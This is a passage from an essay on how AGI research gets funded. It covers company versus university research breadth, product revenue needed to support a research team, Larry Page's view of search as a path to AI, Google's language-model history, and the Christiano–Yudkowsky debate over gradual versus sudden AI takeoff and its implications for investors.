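Here *p<sub>i</sub>* and *p<sub>j</sub>* are the shares of research on two topics, *d<sub>ij</sub>* is the distance between them, and the sum runs over all pairs. A company that divides its papers equally between two topics 0.8 apart scores 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.2. If it puts 90% of its papers into one topic, the score falls to 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.072.

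Klinger and his colleagues compared the diversity of recent papers with and without company authors, using three measures with three versions each. For each version, they drew random samples of 1,000 papers and repeated this 30 times. On average, the company papers were less diverse on all nine versions. Companies favoured subjects such as advertising, product recommendations and graphics chips. Universities did relatively more on health, law and ethics, and on methods other than deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers.

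The result is weaker for individual organisations. Klinger and his colleagues ran 18 versions of a regression on 188 organisations, adjusting for how much each one published. The difference between companies and other organisations was statistically significant at the 5% level in only five versions, though companies were narrower in each of those. Some of the narrowest organisations were universities, including MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. Those universities also work closely with companies, so the two groups are hard to separate.

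Newer measurements mostly agree that companies range less widely:

- Houssard (2025), in *Towards Industrial Convergence*, examined about 9,250 papers that came with computer code. University papers covered more topics in all four fields of AI that he compared. Papers with even one industry author tended to combine topics in more conventional ways. The companies' code, on the other hand, used a wider mixture of programming languages.
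- Liang, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research*, covered 25 years and found that university teams did more novel work, while company teams were several times more likely to produce a state-of-the-art model.
- Zhao, Zhao and Zhang (2026), in *Exploring Novelty Differences between Industry and Academia*, compared 17,783 papers and 25,305 US patents on language processing. They scored each by how unusual its combination of methods, tools, datasets and measures was. Universities scored higher, most clearly on patents, but the data stop in 2022, when ChatGPT had only just appeared.

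These measures track the range of topics a laboratory studies, not how general its systems are. A laboratory that works only on language models would score badly on all of them, even though its product can do more kinds of work than any earlier software. The studies do support a different worry, that companies explore few routes to better AI. Klinger and his colleagues point out that backpropagation, the method used to train modern neural networks, was for decades little more than interesting mathematics. If deep learning turns out to lack something essential, progress will depend on someone having kept working on an alternative.

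The studies also count only what companies choose to publish, so they reveal little about how customers affect unpublished work. Strauss and colleagues found that 4% of generative-AI papers from five leading companies dealt with high-stakes problems that arise in use, such as medical errors and misinformation, compared with 6% from six universities. Those companies have millions of customers and must know a lot about such problems, but they have commercial reasons to keep quiet. Roughly Daily relays a report on a July 2026 preprint which found that more than half of private AI companies worth over $1 billion had never led a scientific paper. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that the most capable models are also the least transparent.

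### How big does the side business have to be?

A founder who accepts some distraction in exchange for independence still needs to know how much to expect. Goertzel wanted a research team of 33, at $5 million a year. If a product with an assumed profit margin of 20% had to pay for the whole team, it would need to bring in $5 million ÷ 0.20 = $25 million a year, of which $20 million would cover the product's own costs.

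If three-quarters of the costs go on staff, at Goertzel's average of $130,000 each, that $15 million would pay for about 115 people. The company would have between three and four people working for customers for every one working on AGI.

Some of the product work might also help the research. If half the product staff are engineers, and a tenth of their engineering replaces work the researchers would otherwise have to do, that help is worth 3% of revenue. Each dollar of sales then supports 23 cents of research instead of 20, so the company needs $21.7 million in revenue and about 100 product staff. The table shows the same calculation for other margins.

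| Assumed profit margin | Revenue needed, no reuse | Product staff | Revenue needed, a tenth reused | Product staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $50.0 million | 260 | $37.4 million | 194 |
| 20% | $25.0 million | 115 | $21.7 million | 100 |
| 40% | $12.5 million | 43 | $11.8 million | 41 |

The profit margin matters much more than how much of the engineering can be reused in research. At a 20% margin, two-thirds of the engineering would have to be reusable to halve the sales the company needs. Product work can also add to the research work, as when Voss's team had to strip out its call-centre rules. If the added work equals a tenth of the product work, the company needs $29.4 million in sales and 136 product staff.

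These figures leave out taxes, the money needed to start the business, and the years before it makes a profit. They also hold only if the owners give every dollar of profit to research. Voss does not say how profitable his call-centre work was, but at a 20% margin his $100 million in sales would have left $20 million, enough to fund Goertzel's team for four years.

### Three ways to protect the research

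Voss has tried three remedies, sometimes more than one at once.

The first was a separate laboratory. Adaptive AI dealt with the telephone customers and AGI Innovations did the research, so no customer could ask the researchers for a rule. This gives the best day-to-day protection, but it is expensive. Reuse falls to almost nothing unless the two companies deliberately share code, and the laboratory still depends on a single business. The separation also does not bind the person in charge. The Earley AI Podcast introduces Voss as chief executive of both AGI Innovations and Aigo, and running a research company did not stop him taking an AGI prototype into call centres.

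Alternating between products and research suits a company too small to do both properly. Everyone can concentrate on one goal, and the product years can keep a team together. Most of Voss's current staff have been on the project for eight years or more, so they were there during the call-centre period and know the system well. Their knowledge is probably worth more than any code they saved. The drawback was that the product came first for about five years, although the research never stopped completely. It is also hard to know when to switch back, since a business that is earning money always has another customer to satisfy.

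The third remedy is to run the product and the research on one engine. Aigo's engine stores knowledge as a network of linked concepts. In a test that Voss and Jovanović report, it carried out a million searches in under half a second, while an ordinary database of the same type took more than 12 minutes. Improvements like this can help both customers, who spend less time waiting on the line, and research, because a machine has to consult its memory constantly while it learns.

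A company that shares an engine can limit the damage by keeping each customer's rules in a separate layer that it can later remove. Voss's team was able to remove its rules. But a removable layer doesn't preserve abilities that customers never ask for. Aigo's product lost the ability to see because taking telephone orders doesn't require it, and the team had to restore that ability when it returned to AGI. Sharing an engine therefore works best when the product needs most of the abilities an AGI would need.

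## The case for web search as a direct path to AGI

Web search looked like a product that would eventually need all of those abilities. Larry Page, who founded Google with Sergey Brin in 1998, thought a perfect search engine would be an artificial intelligence. Google could spend years working towards one while earning money from an imperfect search engine.

### Page's ultimate search engine

In Academy of Achievement's *Larry Page*, an October 2000 interview, Page called artificial intelligence "the ultimate version of Google". He said it would understand everything on the web and exactly what each user wanted, so it could answer almost any question. Google was nowhere near that, he said, but could get "incrementally closer", and this was basically what the company worked on.

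In May 2002 Page gave a talk at Stanford University with Eric Schmidt, Google's chief executive. According to O'Reilly's *Artificial Intelligence*, Page said that Google would fulfil its mission only when its search engine was "AI-complete". Computer scientists use this term for a task that only a system with general intelligence could do perfectly. The two men also discussed whether Google would always be a search engine. The answer, recorded in Stanford eCorner's *Envisioning the Future for Google* (2002), was that it would, because a search engine that can answer any question "can do basically anything".

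Afflictor's *Oh, We're Really Making An AI* quotes a 2014 article in which the technology writer Kevin Kelly recalls talking to Page at a Google party around 2002. Kelly asked what Google expected to get out of free web search when so many companies already offered it. "Oh, we're really making an AI," Page replied. Kelly recalled this some 12 years later, but it agrees with what Page was saying in public at the time.

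In February 2007 Page told the American Association for the Advancement of Science that some people at Google were really trying to build artificial intelligence, and on a large scale. He thought it was closer than most people believed, and expected it to depend more on a huge amount of computation than on clever algorithms. *Google Founder* (2007), a thread on a forum about text compression, includes a listener's transcript of his reasoning. Page argued that the program behind intelligence is probably not very complicated, because human DNA contains the instructions for starting up a brain and takes up about 600 megabytes when compressed, less than Windows or Linux.

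Google's actual plans seem to have been vaguer. Goertzel gave a talk there a few months later, and in *Is Google Secretly Creating an AGI?* (2007) he recalls that Peter Norvig, the director of research, introduced him with a joke. Norvig said Page had asked whether they should be doing something about strong AI, so he had entered "Human-level intelligence" in the planning spreadsheet for 2030. Within an hour a colleague had added a Macintosh version, due 90 days later.

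### The argument and its gap

Page's remarks amount to an argument with three premises:

1. A perfect search engine has to understand any question and any document, so it needs general intelligence.
2. Each improvement towards a perfect search engine makes money.
3. Search supplies the text, computers and users that an AI needs in order to learn.

If all this is right, a search company avoids the problems that Goertzel and Voss had. It always has something to sell, and its users reward it for making its search engine more general.

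A perfect search engine would probably need general intelligence if it had to answer literally any question. In 2006 Page imagined a user asking, "what should I ask Larry?" No web page contains the answer, so the search engine would need some knowledge of the user, of Page, and of what makes a question worth asking. But many searches are for something already written down, such as a train timetable or a bank's home page, and the search engine only has to find it.

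*In 2000 Larry Page said Google was ‘nowhere near’ the ultimate search* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that Google's revenue from search advertising was $80 million a year in 2000, by Page's figure, and just under $200 billion in 2024. At the 2024 rate, Google took in $5 million, the amount Goertzel wanted for a year of AGI research, about every 13 minutes. *A new kind of mind* (Bownds, 2009) quotes Kelly's prediction that the smarter the web became, the more money it would make, and the smarter it would then get.

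A perfect search engine might require general intelligence even if the profitable steps towards it don't lead there. A student has to understand history to get full marks on every possible history exam. But the student can raise their marks for a long time by memorising the answers to old exams, and this doesn't gradually turn into understanding. A company that wants a better search engine by next quarter will naturally start with similar shortcuts.

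### Ranking pages without understanding them

Google's first big improvement to search was to rank pages using the links between them. Existing search engines looked for pages that contained the user's words, so a search for "Stanford" returned more or less random pages that mentioned Stanford. Larry Page had been collecting the web's links for a possible dissertation, with no plan to build a search engine. When he used them to rank pages, universities came out in roughly the order one would expect.

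The method, PageRank, treats a link as a recommendation and gives more weight to recommendations from pages that are themselves highly recommended. In its simplest form, each page divides its score equally among the pages it links to:

*r*(*p*) = Σ *r*(*q*) / *L*(*q*)

Here *r*(*p*) is the score of page *p*, the sum runs over every page *q* that links to it, and *L*(*q*) is the number of links on *q*. Suppose page A links to B and C, B links to C, and C links to A. If the scores must add up to 1, they are 0.4 for A, 0.2 for B and 0.4 for C. A has the same score as C, despite having one incoming link rather than two, because its link comes from a page that has a high score and links to nothing else. The full method also allows for a reader who sometimes jumps to a page at random.

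This calculation doesn't use the words on the pages. Translating all three pages into Finnish wouldn't change their scores. The scores reflect a lot of understanding, but it is the understanding of the people who read the pages and decided to link to them.

Google later learned from its users' behaviour as well. Suppose most people who search for "jaguar top speed" skip the first two results, click on the third and stay there. The search engine can move that page to the top for the next person without determining whether "jaguar" means the cat or the car. An exhibit from the U.S. Department of Justice, which sued Google over its dominance of search, lists three fundamental ranking signals: links from other pages, words in the document, and clicks.

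The case also made public internal slides from Google (2023) in which an employee wrote, "We do not understand documents. We fake it." The employee explained that Google had minimal ability to understand documents directly, so it watched how people reacted to them and memorised the responses.

This is the strongest evidence against the idea that improving a search engine automatically means building an AI. Google greatly improved search, and made a great deal of money, by using other people's understanding. It did so because this was the quickest way to a good result, which is much the same reason Voss's programmers had for writing a rule about last year's roses.

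But memorised clicks don't help much with a query that nobody has typed before. In 2019 such queries still made up 15% of the billions of searches Google received each day. A search company that has already made the most of links and clicks therefore has a commercial reason to work on language understanding. The same internal slides describe search as perhaps the best setting in the world for this work, and suggest that a solution could carry over to many other uses.

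### Counting phrases

Google's early work on language mostly involved counting words. A language model assigns probabilities to sequences of words, which is useful for guessing what somebody meant to type. Noam Shazeer joined Google in 2000 and used one in a spelling corrector the following year. Jeff Dean, now Google's chief scientist, told Patel in *Jeff Dean & Noam Shazeer* that he tried to defeat it with "scrumbled uggs Bundict" and it suggested scrambled eggs Benedict.

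Translation needed a much larger model. When a program has several possible English versions of a Chinese sentence, a language model can help it choose the one that sounds most like English. In *Large Language Models in Machine Translation*, Brants, Popat and colleagues (2007) trained theirs on up to 2 trillion tokens, which are words and other small pieces of text. They counted how often short sequences of tokens, called n-grams, occurred, and collected up to 300 billion n-grams.

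Most such models at the time used sequences of two or three words, but Google's used five. If "I really like this" occurs 1,000 times on the web and "I really like this restaurant" occurs 17 times, the model gives "restaurant" a probability of 1.7% after the first four words. If a five-word sequence never occurs, the model falls back on a shorter one.

The system began as an entry in an annual DARPA contest. Contestants received 500 sentences on a Monday and had until Friday to translate them. Google won easily but could not release the system because it took 12 hours to translate one sentence. It looked up statistics on disk about 100,000 times for every word. Dean spent two or three months with the team compressing them to fit in the memory of 200 machines. This cut the time per sentence to around a tenth of a second, roughly 400,000 times faster. Google then began to use large language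 models for other products, such as search autocomplete.

Brants and Xu (2009), in *Distributed Language Models*, report that translations improved by a nearly constant amount with each doubling of the training text, even at 2 trillion tokens. This seemed to support Page's view that AI was mainly a matter of computation, but it also means that each further gain of the same size takes twice as much text as the last.

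Counting phrases also has a limit that more computers can do little to overcome. In the 2007 forum thread, Matt Mahoney, who ran a text-compression benchmark, estimated that a gigabyte of text is enough to find exact matches for sequences of about three words, and 10 terabytes for about five. The two extra words take 10,000 times as much text, or 100 times for each word. At this rate, matching ten words would take ten billion times as much text as matching five. Mahoney thought that matching text this way was not AI but got Google closer to it.

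Shazeer and Dean told Patel that they never expected n-gram models to become artificial intelligence. So Google's product made money and improved steadily at a task that would need general intelligence to do perfectly, but the technique behind it could not have produced general intelligence.

### From word vectors to BERT

An n-gram model treats "dog" and "puppy" as unrelated entries in a list, so what it learns about one doesn't carry over to the other. Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013), in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, described a way to fix this that takes little computation. They also thought that scaling up the old techniques would no longer bring much progress on many tasks. For many languages, for example, only a few billion words of text or less were available.

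Their method represents each word as a vector, a list of several hundred numbers. In one version, the program takes a word from a text, predicts the words near it, and adjusts the numbers to improve its predictions. Words that occur in similar surroundings end up with similar vectors. The directions between vectors are also meaningful. For example, subtracting the vector for "big" from the vector for "biggest" and adding the vector for "small" gives a result closest to the vector for "smallest".

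Mikolov and his colleagues tested this with nearly 20,000 analogies. On those about meaning, such as matching countries with their capitals, the new method got 55% right, compared with 23% for an older kind of neural language model trained on the same text. But each word still had only one vector, whatever sentence it appeared in. In a second paper, *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (2013), Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues pointed out that the meanings of "Air" and "Canada" do not easily combine into that of "Air Canada".

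The transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, lets the other words in a sentence change a word's vector. Take the sentence "She put the cake in the oven and set it to 180 degrees." To work out a new vector for "it", the network first calculates how relevant every word is. It might give "oven" a weight of 0.7, "cake" 0.1 and the rest 0.2 between them. It then takes a weighted average:

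*z<sub>i</sub>* = Σ *a<sub>ij</sub>* *v<sub>j</sub>*

Here *z<sub>i</sub>* is the new vector for word *i*, *v<sub>j</sub>* is the information from word *j*, and the weights *a<sub>ij</sub>* add up to 1. This operation is called attention, and a transformer repeats it through many layers. The network learns how to calculate the weights during training.

LSTMs, the usual networks for language at the time, read one word after another. In The Batch's *AI Transformed*, Shazeer recalls that he heard colleagues in the hallway talking about replacing LSTMs with attention, and joined in. A transformer can process a whole sequence at once, which suits modern chips because they do arithmetic much faster than they fetch numbers from memory. The researchers first tested it on translation.

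BERT, which Google released in 2018, is a transformer that learns to predict hidden words in ordinary text from the words on both sides. Google added it to search a year later. Google's *Understanding searches better than ever before* gives the example "2019 brazil traveler to usa need a visa". The old system missed the importance of "to" and returned pages for Americans going to Brazil, but BERT recognized that the traveler was going from Brazil to the United States. BERT also made mistakes, such as giving a community called South Nebraska as its best guess for the state south of Nebraska. It at first helped with one in ten English searches in the United States, and Search Engine Land (2020) reported a year later that Google was using it on almost every English query.

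Shazeer now applies Page's old term, "AI complete", to predicting the next word, arguing that a system that did this really well could do pretty much anything. This argument has the same gap, because n-gram models predict the next word too. Neural networks have got much further than n-gram models, but we know that from their results and could not have inferred it from how hard the task is to do perfectly.

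### Did search produce these ideas or pay for them?

The spelling corrector came from a product need. The translation model came from a research contest, and engineers then made it usable. Word vectors came from research, and Mikolov and his colleagues listed translation and information retrieval only as applications that the vectors might improve. The transformer also came from research, although translation gave its developers a clear problem to solve. BERT began as research and was later used in search.

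Translation seems to have contributed more than web page ranking. A translation program has to produce sentences that may never have existed before, so it needs a better model of language than a search engine, which can rely on people's reactions to existing pages. Google cared about both because its mission was to make information useful to everyone. That made the mission a better guide to AI research than the ranking business alone would have been.

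Some of the most important work began with little connection to any product. Dean had written his undergraduate thesis on neural networks in 1990 and found that they needed about a million times more computing power to be useful. Around 2011 he started a group at Google to train large ones. His team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network on 10 million frames from YouTube videos, and one of its artificial neurons learned to respond to cats, although none of the frames were labeled. The group belonged to Brin's division, and in Stanford eCorner's *Sergey Brin (Google & Alphabet)* (2025), Brin remembers telling Dean to do whatever he wanted.

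Shazeer's career followed a similar pattern on a smaller scale. In 2000 he planned to work at Google for a while, earn enough to live on, and then spend as long as he liked on AI. He says it "totally worked out exactly according to plan", except that he did the AI research at Google.

Search gave Google computers on a scale that few other companies had, and later the specialised chips that Google designed for neural networks. Search's other advantages mattered less than the third premise suggests. Search Engine Roundtable's *New Court Docs* quotes a court calling user behaviour data the "bread and butter of Google's scale advantage", but language models learned mainly from text, not clicks. Much of that text was on the open web, where companies without a search engine could also collect it, as OpenAI did.

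### Why the chatbot came from another company

By 2017 Google had the transformer, the data centres, the chips and a very large income. But OpenAI, not Google, made language models a mass product when it released ChatGPT in late 2022. Brin says Google "for sure messed up". He says it did not take the transformer paper all that seriously, underinvested in the computing power to scale it up, and was too scared to show chatbots to the public because they "say dumb things". He adds that some of the people who saw the opportunity had come from Google, including Ilya Sutskever, who co-wrote the second word-vector paper.

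Google had more to lose than a new company did. Most people blame the page when a search engine links to one with a mistake in it, but they blame the company when its chatbot makes the mistake. A page of links also has room for several advertisements, and it was not obvious in 2020 that a single written answer would earn as much. Brin does not mention advertising as a reason, so its role here is a guess. But if advertising played any part, the second premise was wrong about one of the most important steps, because a big move towards Page's ultimate search engine may have looked like a threat to Google's revenue.

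Google managed to change direction, unlike many expert-system firms of the 1980s. It released its own chatbot, Bard, in February 2023 and later renamed it Gemini.

### How Page's forecast has turned out

Google now offers search results much like what Page described in 2000. In May 2025 it added AI Mode, a tab in which a Gemini model answers in ordinary language instead of listing links. That December it put a version of Gemini 3 into AI Mode for users worldwide. Google argued that the new model's reasoning would improve its answers to complicated questions.

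The answers still contain errors, so users do not always get Page's "right thing." Dean told Patel that one cause is training, which mixes trillions of tokens together in the model's internal numbers, so the model may give the wrong date for an event. The model is much more reliable about text in its input, so a traditional search engine can now be used to find relevant pages for it to read. The model cannot read the whole web each time, because standard attention compares every token with every other, so twice as much text takes four times as much computation. Models could handle millions of tokens when Dean spoke in early 2025, but the web has trillions.

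Page was right that AI would take an enormous amount of computation, but less right about clever algorithms. Brin, who was working on AI at Google again by 2025, thinks better algorithms have contributed more than extra computing power over the past decade, and Dean thinks they have contributed at least as much. The argument from DNA may explain the mistake. A small genome suggests that the program for a learning system can be short, as the code for a transformer is, but a short program can still be very hard to find.

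Goertzel argued in 2007 that AGI was a deep conceptual problem and that Google, whose culture was about great code and masses of data, would keep producing narrow AI. He predicted that if Google ever got an AGI, it would buy it rather than build it. Google bought the AGI company DeepMind in 2014, but Google's own employees invented the transformer three years later, using a great deal of code and data. That refutes Goertzel only if language models are on the way to AGI, which he doubts.

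## The case that every stage towards AGI will be profitable

Page was talking about one product, but the more general claim is that any route to AGI passes through systems worth paying for, so each stage will fund the next without a patient donor. In the 1990s Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, turned this idea into a timetable.

### Lizards, mice, monkeys and people

Moravec estimated how much computing power a robot would need by starting from the human retina. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, roughly ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 1 billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching a whole human brain takes about 100 million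 MIPS, and matching a smaller brain takes less.

In his book *Robot* (1999) and in articles from the same period, he forecast four generations of "universal robots", general-purpose machines for homes and businesses. His computing figures varied slightly between publications.

| Generation | Expected around | Comparable animal | MIPS | New ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2010 | Lizard | 3,000–5,000 | Runs ready-made programs for many different chores |
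| Second | 2020 | Mouse | 100,000 | Learns on the job from success and failure |
| Third | 2030 | Monkey | 3–5 million | Rehearses a task in a mental simulation first |
| Fourth | 2040 | Human | 100 million | Reasons abstractly |

Moravec modeled the plan on evolution. Natural intelligence had developed through a long chain of animals that could each survive, and he thought artificial intelligence could develop through a chain of robots that would each find buyers, without anyone needing a grand theory of the mind.

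The first generation did not arrive in 2010, because nobody had the software. Robot vacuum cleaners had sold in the millions by then, but they could only vacuum. Computers were already fast enough. A fast desktop processor in 2010 could run more than 100,000 MIPS, Moravec's figure for a mouse. By 2020 a single AI chip could do more operations per second than his figure for a human, although its simple arithmetic is not quite equivalent to his instructions. The lack of software suggests that some theory was needed after all.

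The abilities also came in a different order, with AI learning to write essays before it could do housework. Moravec might have expected this, since he pointed out in 1988 that it is easier to make a computer do well on an intelligence test than to give it the perception and movement of a one-year-old.

He also tried to put the first stage into practice. In 2003 he co-founded Seegrid, a Pittsburgh company whose driverless trucks move goods around factories and warehouses. The trucks navigate using cameras and a method he had helped invent, the evidence grid, which divides space into small cells and estimates the probability that each one contains something solid. If a cell starts at even odds and three independent camera readings each favour "solid" by two to one, the odds rise to 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 to one, a probability of 89%. Seegrid went through a bankruptcy reorganisation in 2014–15 but was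 still selling trucks in the 2020s. So there was a market for a robot with some of a lizard's skill at getting around, but customers wanted it to move pallets, and two decades of sales did not lead to a robot with the abilities of a mouse.

### Kurzweil's small steps

Ray Kurzweil made a similar argument about AI in general in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He expected strong AI, his term for AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence, to arrive through many small steps, each with its own economic justification. A company that refused to take the next step would lose business to one that did. Kurzweil also helped spread the opposite term, "narrow AI", which Goertzel (2007) believed he had picked up from Kurzweil.

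Kurzweil's argument has the same gap as Page's. It explains why companies keep improving their products, but not why the improvements should lead to general intelligence.

Kurzweil's technical plan also fits his economic argument poorly. He expected researchers to scan human brains, build working emulations of them, and use what they learned to design an AI that could improve itself. Hospitals might buy a scanner that is twice as good, but an employer would have no more use for half of an emulated brain than for Goertzel's infant.

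Goertzel replied to Kurzweil in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 2007. According to a summary of the paper by Proulx (2007), he treated steady incremental progress as one family of scenarios among several, alongside dead ends and various kinds of Singularity. He thought Kurzweil was too confident and wanted his forecasts to include confidence intervals. Goertzel's alternative to brain scanning, the plan behind Novamente's virtual pets, was also incremental. The pets failed to fund his research, which suggests that he was right to want forecasts to allow for more uncertainty.

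### A slightly worse version comes first

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gave a more careful argument that did not depend on robots or brain scans. Before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, somebody will probably build a slightly worse one, because that is easier. The slightly worse one would already transform the economy, so the world would be changing very quickly before the most powerful systems arrived.

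*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes Christiano as taking over the gradualist side from the economist Robin Hanson, who debated Yudkowsky in 2008. But the gradual takeoff Christiano expected is still fast. He expected world output to double within some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year. At 3% a year, doubling takes about 23 years.

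Christiano also argued that if someone can raise $X to train an AGI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it was almost certainly worthwhile for someone to raise half as much and train an AI that could "merely radically transform the world", since this would bring six months of enormous profits. A lone inventor is therefore unlikely to stumble on AGI before many investors have entered the market.

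Christiano's claim is about the last few years before AGI. If we repeat the halving ten times, back over five years, a $100 billion project shrinks to about $98 million, and a system that much cheaper is too different to count as a slightly worse version of the same thing. Christiano could therefore be right about the final stages even if Goertzel had nothing to sell in 2010. Moravec and Kurzweil needed every stage to be profitable, which is much harder to defend.

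### Chimpanzees

In September 2021 Yudkowsky discussed the essay in an online chat and then argued with Christiano. His main counterexample in the transcript (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021) is the chimpanzee. He estimated that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's "tech" but nowhere near 10% of our effect on the world. They can't drive cars, for example, even with ten times as many accidents as people. If a brain so similar to ours can achieve so little, an AI could also be one small improvement away from enormous value while its owners have almost nothing to sell.

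Moravec had seen the same history as a chain of viable products. But an animal only has to feed itself and reproduce, and no customer will pay for a product that does only that.

In another example, Yudkowsky asked which earlier company had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and a tenth of Amazon's market value. He also compared AI that improves itself to a nuclear pile, where a small difference in how many further neutrons each neutron releases on average determines whether the reaction dies out or grows. After 10,000 generations, a population of neutrons shrinks to about one 22,000th of its original size if that average is 0.999, but grows about 22,000-fold if it is 1.001.

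Christiano had already answered the chimpanzee argument in his essay. Evolution did not select chimpanzees for inventing tools, doing science or passing on knowledge, so a fairly simple change could make them far better at all three. AI developers do select for useful abilities like these, and will adopt any simple change that improves them as soon as they find it, so AI should become useful more steadily than apes did.

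Dogs illustrate Christiano's point. Chimpanzees are more closely related to humans and outperform dogs on many tests of reasoning, but a trained sheepdog can sell for thousands of pounds because breeders selected its ancestors for herding. The example supports Christiano's case that narrow AI products can pay for AGI, but it gives less support to the idea that they lead to it. Centuries of breeding for commercial value produced excellent sheepdogs but no progress towards an animal that could do human intellectual work.

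Yudkowsky thought the answer missed what matters about human evolution. Natural selection turned something like a chimpanzee into a human with a fairly small number of genetic changes, and humans could eventually build nuclear plants, although they had not been selected for that. So some small changes must open up many abilities at once. Developers might first find something less general and very profitable, but he saw no reason to assume they would.

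### Did evolution miss something, or was there nothing to sell?

The disagreement now turns on why other apes never developed much culture. Richard Ngo, in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, considered three explanations and put rough probabilities on which was the most important:

- Advanced culture is not much use to an animal without near-human abilities in other areas (40%).
- Culture would have been useful, but evolution did not directly select for it (45%).
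- Skills such as language are too complex to acquire without those other abilities (15%).

Only the second fits Christiano's answer well. The other two suggest that some abilities become valuable, or even possible, only once several others are in place, much as Goertzel believed about the parts of his design.

Ngo cites experiments on copying that show how the first explanation could work. If each attempt to copy a skill succeeds 90% of the time, the first failure comes on average at the tenth attempt. At 95% it comes at the twentieth, and at 99% at the hundredth. The same arithmetic applies to software that must get many steps right in a row. A program that is 90% reliable at each step finishes a 20-step job 12% of the time. At 95% it finishes 36% of the time, and at 99% it finishes 82% of the time. Steady technical progress can therefore turn a useless product into a useful one rather quickly,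 without any single breakthrough.

Ngo also doubted that developers would always notice the simple changes. The field dismissed neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised an early type in their book *Perceptrons*. If people overlook an idea while computers get faster, it may cause a bigger jump when somebody tries it. Developers may also be unable to select directly for what they want. They might train a system on tasks that are easy to score and hope that general ability follows, which would put them in much the same position as evolution.

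On the other hand, Ngo argues that people can fill in for an AI's missing abilities, which seems to merit more attention than it got in the 2021 exchange. A wild animal has to find food, avoid predators and raise its young to survive and reproduce, whereas a program that can draft usable code but not test it can still save a programmer an hour. This makes the early stages of AI much easier to sell than the early stages of human evolution would have been.

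Quintin Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, goes further and rejects using human evolution to predict a sudden jump in AI abilities. Even on Ngo's more cautious view, the example of chimpanzees shows that a threshold is possible but gives little evidence of how likely one is. Ngo moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff.

### Two curves and an investor

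An investor would care a great deal which of them was right. Suppose we could measure progress towards AGI on a scale from 0 to 100. On a smooth curve, the yearly value of the best AI starts at $1 billion and doubles with every ten points:

*V* = 2<sup>*a*/10</sup>

Here *V* is the value in billions of dollars and *a* is progress. On a threshold curve, the value stays at $1 billion until progress reaches at least 90 points, and then jumps. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* describes such a world, in which a single insight takes AI from far below human level to human level or beyond.

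| Progress | Value per year, smooth curve | Value per year, threshold curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| 20 | $4 billion | $1 billion |
| 50 | $32 billion | $1 billion |
| 80 | $256 billion | $1 billion |
| 90 | $512 billion | $1 billion |
| 100 | $1,024 billion | $1,024 billion |

At the halfway point, someone asks the investor for $40 billion to pay for the next ten points. We assume for simplicity that the company collects all the value and has no running costs. On the smooth curve, the investment raises income from $32 billion to $64 billion a year and pays for itself in 15 months. If the next step then looks doubtful, the investor can stop.

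On the threshold curve, the same $40 billion buys nothing that a customer would notice. The investor has to pay for all five remaining steps, $200 billion in total, before income rises at all. This could still be an excellent investment. Counting only the first year's extra income of $1,023 billion, it breaks even if the chance of success is about 20%. But the investor cannot learn from sales whether the chance is 20% or 2%, and so has to trust the people building the system, as Goertzel was asking donors to do.

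Income also measures progress only if the curve is smooth. A company earning $32 billion a year is then halfway, whereas on the threshold curve a company earning $1 billion a year could be at 5 points or 85. Real investors don't know which curve applies, or whether the company is on a route to 100. A company could earn $32 billion a year from a technique that will never get past 60, and its accounts would look just as good as those of a company that will reach 100.

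Real companies also keep only part of the value they create. Yudkowsky pointed out that competition between firms selling similar products can hold their earnings far below what the products are worth to users.

### What would separate the two views

Christiano and Yudkowsky tried to find something to bet on. Their best candidate was Codex, a code-writing model that OpenAI had released a few weeks earlier. Christiano expected its income to climb quickly to an initial level below $10 million a year, then double roughly every year. Yudkowsky would not have been very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years or took a massive leap within two. They considered a bet that Christiano would win if income grew smoothly and Yudkowsky would win if it jumped, with no winner if it stagnated. They did not settle the terms that night.

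At Christiano's rate of one doubling a year, annual revenue of $10 million takes more than 13 years to reach $100 billion. If a product got there in five years through a series of moderately better versions, growth would be faster than his rate but still smooth, which would support his view. A sudden jump would be a product earning $100 billion a year when its closest predecessor had earned almost nothing. Christiano argued that if AI could end the world out of nowhere, products of that size should sometimes come out of nowhere too.

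Yudkowsky argued that regulation might keep some stages from being profitable. He said that designing a vaccine already takes only a day, and the rest of the wait is for permission to sell it. Similarly, he said, a company whose technology was about to end the world might be able to build a true self-driving car, but regulators wouldn't approve it in time. It is therefore fairest to look for jumps in sales in a lightly regulated market, such as programming tools. Language-model sales since 2023 are the first long record from such a market.

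Even a perfectly smooth record would not rule out Yudkowsky's view. He thought that within ten years there might be a "super Codex" and a hundred-billion-dollar industry in AI companions, with AGI still to come. Suppose a decade of smooth growth has an 80% chance of happening if the gradual view is right and a 40% chance if the threshold view is right. Someone who started with even odds should, after seeing such a decade, favour the gradual view by two to one, which still leaves the threshold view a one-in-three chance of being right.

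The origin of each more general system would be more informative. Yudkowsky could imagine a trillion dollars going into AI research while the decisive system was a strange prototype "off to one side", as the Wright brothers' aeroplane was to the transport industry. Christiano expected it to come from the middle of the industry, where investors had already paid for all the easy improvements. If a small laboratory with no sales built a system that could learn a wider range of work than the best-selling models, that would count against Christiano's view, however smoothly those models' income had grown. His view, and investors' reliance on smooth growth curves, would gain support if each more general system kept being the successor of a profitable one.

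## Funding AGI research without a product

A laboratory with nothing to sell needs long-term funding, and donors, investors and parent companies all want something in return. Donors give up any financial return, but they have to keep believing in the project and can stop giving at any time. Investors get a share of the company, which they eventually have to sell for more than they paid. A parent company can cover losses for a decade, but it owns the laboratory and can assign it other work.

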